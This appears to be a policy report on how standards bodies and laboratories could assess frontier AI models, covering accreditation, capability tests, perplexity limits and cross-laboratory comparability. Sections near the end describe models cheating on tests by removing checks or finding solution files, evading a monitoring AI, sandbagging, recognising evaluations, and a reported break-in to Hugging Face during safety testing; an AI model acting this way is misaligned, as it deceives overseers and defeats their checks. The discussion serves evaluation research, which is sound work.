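This comes close to the publishing version, because IEEE puts its name to judgements that rely on other people's assessments. It is good evidence that a standards body can run such a programme, but weaker evidence about frontier models, since the criteria cover the ethical qualities of an AI system in its setting, not whether a general-purpose model could help an attacker. A mark also shows only that a system passed, whereas the Paris signatories want findings that readers can compare.

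NIST writes methods and also runs tests, so it is the best precedent for standards bodies testing models themselves. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits work by NIST's AI centre and UK AISI with "concrete improvements" in OpenAI's systems. But NIST already had scientists and test facilities, so its record doesn't show that a standards body made up of committees could do the same.

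### Guidance for assessing AI products

ISO and IEC are now turning their attention from how companies are assessed to how products are assessed. In June 2024 ANSI proposed a guide to designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, which became ISO/IEC 42007. A scheme specifies what to assess, what requirements it must meet and how to check them. ANSI's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) says that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 was already well under way, while new schemes for certifying AI products were emerging without international guidance.

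The draft attached to the proposal left much for the experts to settle. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, safety, controllability and truthfulness. A table meant to give the usual controls, assessment methods and reference standards for each property was still blank in all those places. According to the draft, a property would probably have to come off the list if nobody could state it as a requirement that an assessor could check.

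They also disagreed about how much weight to give ISO/IEC 42001. Some wanted to certify the developer's management system and its product together, which they thought would give the strongest assurance. Others thought a scheme should concentrate on the AI system, because under ISO/IEC 42001 a company assesses its own risks and sets its own objectives, which may be lower than other people would accept. This objection is strong for frontier models, because the people at risk from a model often aren't the developer's customers and have no say in its objectives.

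The drafters wrote that they were "not sure how to tackle" updates. A developer might fix a fault after certification, and the drafters didn't know how large a change would make the product a different one that needed a new assessment.

A joint working group of SC 42 and CASCO has since taken over the project. The draft went to national bodies for enquiry in August 2026, with comments due by 3 November, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). ANSI originally planned to publish in July 2027. The proposers always meant the document as guidance, so it should help somebody design a scheme for frontier models rather than provide one.

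The guide could still help the proposal by separating the owner of a scheme from the organisations that carry out assessments. The 2024 draft allowed governments, professional associations, purchasing agencies, consumer organisations and assessors to be owners. In the publishing version, the standards body would own the scheme and accredited laboratories would carry out the assessments.

### The Appia Foundation

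An industry group, the Appia Foundation, is working on the same gap between general standards and practical tests. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June. Its 13 initial members include the certifier Nemko, the insurer Armilla AI, industrial companies such as Siemens, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

Appia plans to turn international standards and other frameworks into free specifications that an assessor can apply. One layer will contain requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors check whether the requirements are met. The specifications will come in modules, so a company needs to assess only what is relevant to its role. If OpenAI had shown that a model met a module's requirements, a bank that built a loan adviser on the model could reuse that evidence and assess only what it had added.

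Reusing evidence would avoid much duplicate testing. But if the bank gave the model access to customer accounts or changed its instructions, the model could behave in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Appia will have to specify which changes invalidate the earlier evidence, which is much the same question that proved so difficult in drafting ISO/IEC 42007.

Appia also plans to work only on methods, and its launch announcement doesn't include running tests or publishing scores. Its members can probably agree on specifications faster than 45 countries can, and they include companies that would have to use the results, such as an insurer that wants to price AI risk. But several members also develop the models that assessors would test.

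OpenAI, which helped found Appia, has set out what a report on a frontier model should disclose, including the system the testers used, the tools it had, the resources available and the checks on the results. The report should also cover elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. These items would be a sensible starting point for a common reporting format, whoever publishes it.

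### What a laboratory would need before accreditation

An assessment of a frontier model doesn't need a certifier. A laboratory can report a result without deciding whether the model passes, so countries could agree on how to test models before they agree on how much risk to accept. The relevant standard for testing without certification would be ISO/IEC 17025.

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers named kinds of test. A laboratory accredited to measure electricity use can't claim accreditation for chemical analysis, and a laboratory seeking accreditation to test AI models would need a written method for each ability it wanted to measure. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) distinguish standards, which state what an AI system must achieve, from standardised procedures for checking it, and found that AI governance lacked such procedures, among other things.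 They do list some existing procedures, including methods for measuring classification accuracy and how well image recognition withstands disturbances, but these are much narrower than a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack.

ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own test method, without waiting for ISO to write one, if it can show that the method is fit for purpose. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. For a frontier model, that would mean showing that a test measures real ability at cyberattacks, for example, and estimating how much the result changes from one run to the next.

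Proficiency tests would be harder to arrange. The organiser usually gives each laboratory a score,

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation,

in which the assigned value is the best estimate of the right answer and the standard deviation is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one of 3 or more in either direction is not. Organisers often take the assigned value from the laboratories' own results.

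Suppose six laboratories test the same model on a set of hacking tasks. Five find that it completes about 30% of them, and the sixth, which has built better tools for the model, finds 60%. If the assigned value is 30% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the sixth laboratory's result is six standard deviations above the assigned value, and the laboratory fails. Yet it may be the only one that has found out what the model can do, whereas in a test of refrigerators a reading so far from the others would almost certainly be a mistake.

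An organiser would therefore need a better way to establish the right answer. It could use a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden ability, and see which laboratories found that ability. All the laboratories would also need access to the same version of the model, with the same instructions and safeguards, because a developer can change these without changing the model's name.

Accreditation bodies would need people who can judge this work, and many of those people already work for developers or government institutes. Following the Canadian approach, an accreditation body could begin with a pilot involving one or two experienced laboratories and a few well-understood tests, then use what it learns to write the requirements. It would still need a scheme owner to decide which tests belong in a regular assessment and how much a model can change before it must be tested again.

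## What an assessment of a frontier model would measure

A laboratory that wants accreditation needs a written method for each thing it measures, so somebody has to decide what the laboratory is testing. This is obvious for a refrigerator, but most people use a frontier model through a product that a company runs, so an assessment could examine the model, the product or the company.

### The model, the product or the company

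The bare model is the trained network, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. The product adds instructions, tools such as web search, and filters that block some requests and answers. The organisation is the developer, including its procedures for testing models, releasing them and protecting them from theft.

Suppose a laboratory asks a model 100 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, of which virologists answer 40 correctly on average. The developer supplies a version trained to refuse as little as possible, and it answers 60 correctly. The laboratory then asks the public product the same questions, and its filters let through only two answers. An auditor also finds that the developer has a sound procedure for deciding when to add filters and follows it.

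A model can have a dangerous ability while the product rarely makes that ability available and the company meets its management standard.

Whether to assess the bare model or the product with its filters depends on who will use the result. A school choosing a product needs to know how well the filters work. A government worried about theft needs to know about the bare model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. The bare model also needs to be assessed if anyone can download its weights.

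### How developers test for dangerous abilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies test models for abilities that could lead to severe harm. They begin with threat modelling, in which developers and outside experts work out how someone could, for example, make a biological weapon, and where a model might help. They then choose tests based on that analysis.

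A developer may exempt from these tests any model trained with little computing power, unless it is specialised in a risky field. A model trained mainly on biological sequences, for example, could not be exempted.

The quickest test is a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model judged safe to release, the developer can skip further testing. The comparison takes only days because most of the benchmarks run automatically.

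Comparing a new model with an earlier one carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. Small improvements can also add up to a large one if a developer accepts each model because it is only slightly better than the last. The Forum responds that improvements matter more near a threshold, and that developers can decide in advance how large an improvement, or how long an interval, should trigger deeper testing.

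Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The Forum lists MMLU, a test of general knowledge, among those in common use. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and the test no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

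If a new model isn't clearly weaker than a safe one, the developer can then do a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that attackers need and usually lack, such as practical laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can supply it. When every step of an attack is necessary, one step that the model can't help with is enough to keep the attack out of reach. Developers often conclude that the bottleneck remains if a novice using the model still performs far below expert level. This conclusion is wrong if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, or if an attacker can get the missing skill from a second model.

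A bottleneck assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, and the result depends heavily on how well testers draw out the model's abilities (elicitation). They use a version of the model with few refusals, give it tools and computing time, and try about as hard as a real attacker would. Because people find better ways to use a model after its release, the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating the result as valid for a limited time, so published assessments would need an expiry date.

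A model that gets past every known bottleneck may then be tested in a threat simulation. In biology, novices attempt a harmless version of the dangerous task, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources. The difference in their success rates is called uplift. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 of 40 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, although in such small groups the difference could be due to chance.

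Simulations are more realistic than benchmarks, but they can overstate or understate the risk. Participants get a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. But a harmless substitute task may not reveal help that the model could give with the real one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these studies are very expensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. A regular assessment could likewise run benchmarks for each release and a human trial perhaps once a year.

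The tests differ by field:

| Ability | Example of a test | What a high score means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text | The model can exploit the kinds of flaw in the exercises | Much of a real attack, such as avoiding detection for weeks |
| Biology | Questions about failed virology experiments, with professionals' answers for comparison | The model has knowledge that normally takes expert training | Whether a novice could get the materials and carry out the advice |
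| Autonomous work | The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR | The model can complete long tasks without help | Work with other people, and mistakes that have real consequences |

The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human, not how long the model works. METR put it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, according to a passage by Anthropic that Ftrain quotes. Longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge, so the measure reflects both expertise and the ability to keep going.

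### Tendencies, safeguards, security and effects

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The same set-up can test both. Suppose testers give a model a programming task while a second AI system watches for misbehaviour. If they tell the model to cheat without being noticed, they learn how well it can evade that system. If they say nothing about cheating but leave it able to edit the test that grades its code, they learn how often it cheats without being told to.

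A result of 3% means that the model cheated in 3% of runs with the scenarios and instructions tested. It doesn't cover situations the testers didn't think of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use. The Forum's report leaves out methods for judging whether a model's tendencies match its developer's intentions, so a standards body would have to find them elsewhere.

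To assess safeguards, testers collect harmful requests that the product refuses and rewrite them as "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around the refusal. The score is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Even a low share can be worrying if attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The score also doesn't measure how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

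The security of the weights depends on the company. A developer can hire specialists to try to break in and copy a dummy file that stands in for the weights. If they fail, the defences held against a team with their skills, time and permitted methods. A foreign intelligence service would have more skill and time and fewer limits on its methods, and might recruit an employee. Standards bodies have more experience with security than with the other properties, since ISO/IEC 27001 already covers information security management. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that some models could be dangerous if someone stole their weights during training, and an assessment at launch would be too late to prevent that.

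Effects on users appear only once people use the product. In the passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compares METR's estimate with records from Claude Code, its programming tool. Only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the typical turn was much shorter, partly because users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions. Such records show how people use a model but not whether they are better off. Finding that out requires a trial that compares people with and without access, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

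Effects on society are even harder to attribute to one model. If AI changes employment or elections, it does so through many companies' products at once. A regular report could track these changes, but it would cover AI in general.

### Capability thresholds and ISO's idea of risk

The tests above measure abilities and behaviour, while ISO's risk-management standards are used to assess how likely and how severe a harm would be. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an October 2025 memo by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, compares the two approaches. It examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

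| | Companies' safety frameworks | ISO risk-management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | A set of critical risks named in advance | Those that the organisation finds through a systematic search |
| Trigger for action | A capability threshold, often with little explanation | Criteria that the organisation chooses and justifies |
| Likelihood and severity | Often implicit | Central to the analysis |
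| Testing by outsiders | Included in some frameworks | Rarely included |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Included in some frameworks | Not explicitly covered |
| Revision | Often promised, as the company learns more | Normally every five years for ISO standards |

The frameworks' lists make testing practical because a laboratory can look for a named ability. But a company that looks only for the listed risks may miss a new one. The ISO process is meant to find unexpected risks, but it doesn't specify how to test for them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* recommends combining the two approaches and, in particular, tying each threshold to a level of likelihood and severity.

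This is difficult to do for a frontier model. Suppose 10,000 people have the background to attempt an attack, one in 10,000 of them tries in a given year, and a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of additional successful attacks is

10,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year,

or one every 50 years. If ten times as many people try, it is one every five years. Testing the model supplies only the increase from 1% to 3%, and even that estimate is uncertain. The number of people who might try has to come from police and intelligence services, whose estimates may differ between countries and are often secret.

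A standards body could publish the uplift and leave each government to estimate the risk. The result would be useful as long as nobody presented it as a complete risk assessment.

### Perplexity as a single yardstick

A single number would be attractive because there are so many properties to test. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested perplexity, which developers already calculate, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also referred to perplexity as a way of measuring progress, and called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026), who quotes those words in a piece of the same title, thought the statement amounted to having no limits.

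Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3, or about 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

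Aubard (2026) reports in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that OpenAI published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well it matches the models' apparent usefulness.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. He expects more such abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training,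 but*.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls the measure "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and behaving as intended. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

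| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic chose the index, but OpenAI's own graph also supports the argument. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

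The other drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training in ways that worsen the perplexity without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

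Evidence from models with downloadable weights suggests that a limit would slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the capability scores of models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as those of the best open models. But these models were developed without a limit, and companies under one would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

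Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the weaknesses of his proposal. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its log-perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. If one model splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of words instead gives 1.2 for both. A standards body could easily choose the unit of measurement and the text, though it would have to keep the text out of the models' training data.

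Cheating would be harder to deal with. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z in it, so it would pass any limit on how low perplexity may go. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a larger set of rules, because a flawed first standard could lead to a better one.

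Perplexity also doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. A model that is right more often can still have the worse perplexity if it is too confident when it is wrong.

There is a stronger case for publishing perplexity than for using it alone as a limit. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and shows whether pretraining is speeding up, and in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed it as a possible early sign of new abilities. But it describes the model before reinforcement learning, which is not what customers use, so it can't replace tests of the finished model.

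Kaplan would also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An outside laboratory could test the first two if it had access to the model. The third depends on what happens inside the company, where Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors to check the figures.

### Fairness and political content

Countries can agree on how to calculate perplexity without agreeing on values, but they can't agree on how to measure fairness that way. A bank might use a model to assess 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, where 60 people in one group would repay and 30 in the other would. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 60 and 30. It would pass a test of equal accuracy because it made no mistakes about either group, but it would fail a test of equal approval rates because one group's rate is half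 the other's.

A standards body could define both measures and report both results, but countries would still disagree about which one makes the model fair.

Political content causes a similar problem, because the same answer about a disputed historical event could satisfy one government and break another's rules. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required providers to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

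Laboratories could count how often a model refuses to discuss a topic, or check whether its answers change with the language of the question. But if the committee choosing the questions dropped the most sensitive ones to reach agreement, a model could score well on a test that avoided every subject on which people suspected it of bias. To prevent this, each national body could contribute its own questions, with the results for each set published separately and no overall score.

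Governments may not want to publish the tasks or detailed results of cyber and biological tests, because these could help an attacker.

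## Comparability: when two scores can be set side by side

Once a laboratory has chosen what to test, it still has to produce scores that readers can compare with last month's or with another laboratory's. This is difficult. In late 2024, three government institutes ran the same tests on one model and got different results.

### The same tests in three laboratories

The American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as their network was then called, published the results. One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems, and another, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer.

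| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after corrections (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1, a score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes compared their code and records and traced the gap to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much it let the model write. On SQuAD2.0, the American institute scored 9.4 points above the British one. There was no mistake to correct; the American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions.

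In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can solve a task once and fail it the next time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which two models attempted each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 39.

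Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different laboratories run the same test. The first GSM8K results had poor reproducibility, even though each institute might have got almost the same score if it had repeated its own test.

Uncertainty is the range in which the true value plausibly lies. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A second model that solves 65 may be no better. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would be about 57% to 63%. This calculation covers only chance variation. On SQuAD2.0, the British institute gave a margin of 0.4 points and the American one 0.3, but their scores differed by more than 20 times these margins because neither margin included the effect of each laboratory's choices.

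Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. The institutes used SQuAD2.0 to find out how often the model makes up answers. But if rewriting the instructions can raise the score by several points, the score partly measures the instructions.

The network has since run two more exercises. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea contributed. NAAIMES, as the network is now known, describes the exercise in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

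The same nine took part in the third, on agents. In one half, Singapore ran tests of fraud and information leaks in nine languages, and people in the participating countries checked the grades from two AI judges. On the Farsi tasks, the judges disagreed with the human graders in 22% and 27% of cases. In the other half, the British, European and Australian institutes ran hacking tests from a common starting point, then changed one setting at a time. This design is good for finding which settings matter, but it doesn't show how much three laboratories' results would differ if they worked independently.

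It did reveal faults that comparing laboratories' results might miss. The agents' computers may have malfunctioned in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If every laboratory uses the same faulty task, their results can agree and still be wrong.

Scores from different exercises are even harder to compare. According to UK AISI, the two agents' highest safety pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, while rates in an earlier exercise on conversations reached about 99%. Agents may well be less safe, but the models, topics and amount of data also differed between the exercises.

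### Is there a kilogram for AI?

A kitchen scale is traceable to the kilogram. The manufacturer adjusts it with weights that a calibration laboratory has checked against more accurate weights, and a national measurement institute has checked those against its own realisation of the kilogram. Each step has a stated uncertainty. Two cooks in different countries can therefore follow the same recipe, even though nobody has compared their scales.

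AI test scores for ability cannot be traced to a standard unit, because nobody has defined one. Laboratories can trace only other measurements from a test, such as how long it ran or how much electricity it used.

Some methods get closer by measuring in hours of human work, as METR's time horizon does. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A laboratory with different participants or a different task could get another figure, even though it also measured in hours.

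A fixed model could also serve as a reference weight. CAISI did something similar when it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it first reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks to check its set-up for errors. The weakness of this check is that the reference values came from the company whose model CAISI was testing.

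A standards body could instead choose an open-weight model, fix its version and settings, and ask several experienced laboratories to agree on its scores. An open-weight model would suit this better than a closed one, which its developer can change or withdraw. New laboratories could check their equipment against the agreed scores. This would catch errors like those on GSM8K, but it wouldn't show whether the tests measure anything important.

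### Item response theory

Even if every laboratory tested correctly, their scores would depend on how hard their tasks were. A model that gets 70% on an easy test may be weaker than one that gets 50% on a hard test. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that using only part of a benchmark to save money causes the same problem, because the average then depends on which questions are kept.

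Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, which the Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix. CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

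p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table. CAISI reports them in points, with 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If A is the model's ability in points and D is the task's difficulty, the same formula becomes

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − A) ÷ 400)).

Chess players' Elo ratings, which *AGI-Elo* (2025) adapts to AI, use this formula too, with an opponent in place of the task.

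If a task's difficulty equals the model's ability, the power of ten is 10⁰, or 1, so the model solves the task half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. For a model 400 points higher, the power is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, so its chance of solving the same task is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. The gain in percentage points depends on the weaker model's success rate.

| Weaker model solves the task | Its odds | Odds for a model 400 points higher | That model solves the task |
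|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% of the time |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

The theory can also compare models that haven't taken the same test. Suppose model A solves 80% of an easy test and model B solves 50% of a hard one. A third model, C, solves 60% of the easy test and 20% of the hard one. For simplicity, assume that the tasks within each test are equally difficult. On the easy test, A's odds are 4 to 1 and C's are 1.5 to 1, which puts A about 170 points above C. On the hard test, B's odds are 1 to 1 and C's are 1 to 4, which puts B about 240 points above C. B is therefore about 70 points ahead of A, despite its lower percentage. CAISI used 15 benchmarks to link 35 models in this way.

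The calculation assumes that the gap between two models is the same on every task. If so, it doesn't matter which tasks a laboratory chooses, a property that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls "test-free measurement". The chapter also cautions that a test may draw on several abilities that don't rise and fall together (multidimensionality).

CAISI's own results show how large this problem can be. GLM-5.2 scored about 6 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on a public programming benchmark and 36 below it on a private one. Percentages bunch together near the top of a scale, so comparing odds is fairer. Treating each benchmark as one task, the gap on an odds-based scale is roughly 60 points for the public benchmark and 280 for the private one. The public tasks may have leaked, or the two benchmarks may require different skills. Combining both results on a single scale produces a figure somewhere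 in between, which describes neither well.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that AI systems can solve very hard university maths problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. It recommends describing a system by a set of general capabilities. CAISI partly does this by calculating a separate scale for cyber abilities.

The formula also works poorly at both ends of the scale. It sets no minimum score, but a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of the questions right on a four-option test by guessing. At the top, the five models CAISI compared all scored at least 95% on each of its three maths benchmarks. If a model solves every task, the results fit any sufficiently high ability, so they can't show how far ahead it is.

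Harder tests solve this for a while, but somebody has to link them to the old tests through models tested on both. If each link has a standard uncertainty of 30 points and the errors are independent, the uncertainty over four links is √4 × 30, or 60 points. Comparisons between neighbouring generations of models will therefore be more reliable than comparisons across many years.

### Leaked tasks

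Item response theory can't distinguish between solving a task and remembering the answer. Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a benchmark, but 20 of the 100 tasks were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 60%, and its apparent ability will rise by about 70 points.

The usual countermeasure is to keep the questions or answers private. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES's July best-practice document, includes this advice. The document is meant for independent testers who use existing benchmarks and have a program or an AI judge grade the answers. It builds on NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluation, NIST AI 800-2, and takes three test-design principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should be close to actual use, and costs should stay under control.

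Keeping questions private makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A laboratory could let outside reviewers see private tasks in confidence, and publish the tasks once it has replaced them. It could not put tasks still in use in an ISO standard, because anyone who bought the standard could train a model on them.

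### Different prompts, tools and budgets

Small changes in instructions still affect recent models' scores. For its maths benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also notes that its scores on one widely used programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, budgets and the software that connects a model to its tools.

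Giving every model the same prompt may favour the model that the prompt happens to suit. NAAIMES resolves this by separating how a model produces its answers from how a laboratory grades them. The laboratory should always grade all models the same way. It should also use the same prompts and settings if the aim is to see how models respond to a particular prompt. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, the laboratory should look for conditions that suit that model and report what it tried.

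A laboratory that tries many prompts can end up with one that works only on the tasks used to develop it. The document therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. The first, perhaps two to five tasks, is for observing how the model behaves. The second, usually 70–80% of the total, is for improving prompts and settings. The laboratory calculates its final score only from the remaining 20–30%, which it must not look at beforehand.

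This rule makes final scores on small benchmarks imprecise. A test with 100 tasks would have about 25 left for the final score. If the model solved half of them, the standard error would be 10 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 70%. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb because the number of tasks in each set matters more.

Token budgets can also distort a comparison. In the third joint exercise, one model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in the harder hacking benchmark. Doubling the allowance hardly improved its results, although running out so often had suggested that it needed more. Seah and colleagues recommend setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping. That point may be much higher for a better model.

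### Models that cheat

A model can also get a high score by exploiting a fault in the test. NAAIMES lists several ways: searching for the answers online, removing the checks that a program fails, or finding a solution file left on the computer.

Two laboratories could agree on everything a model did and still publish different scores if they count cheating differently. Suppose a model appears to solve 60 of 100 tasks, but a review finds that it cheated on eight of those 60. If the laboratory ignores the cheating, the score is 60%. If it counts those eight tasks as failures, the score is 52%, and if it leaves them out, the score is 52 out of 92, or 57%.

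To counter cheating, testers can switch off internet access where a task doesn't need it, isolate the computer the model works on, and have another AI system search the records for cheating. People should check a sample of its findings, since it will miss some cases and raise some false alarms. Isolation can also fail. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that during safety testing in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction.

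### Models that suspect a test

Some models detect signs that they are being tested and may change their behaviour. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

A laboratory can't solve this by using only the remaining cases. About 40 of 1,000 runs would remain, and if the model misbehaves in one run in 100, there is a two-in-three chance that those 40 contain no misbehaviour. A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does. NAAIMES says that measuring this hidden awareness is still a subject of research.

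A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of what it tends to do than for tests of what it can do. Recognising a maths exam doesn't make a model better at maths, although it could deliberately do worse. But suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of runs and suspects a test in 96%, while another misbehaves in 3% and suspects a test in 30%. These figures don't show that the first model would behave better in actual use.

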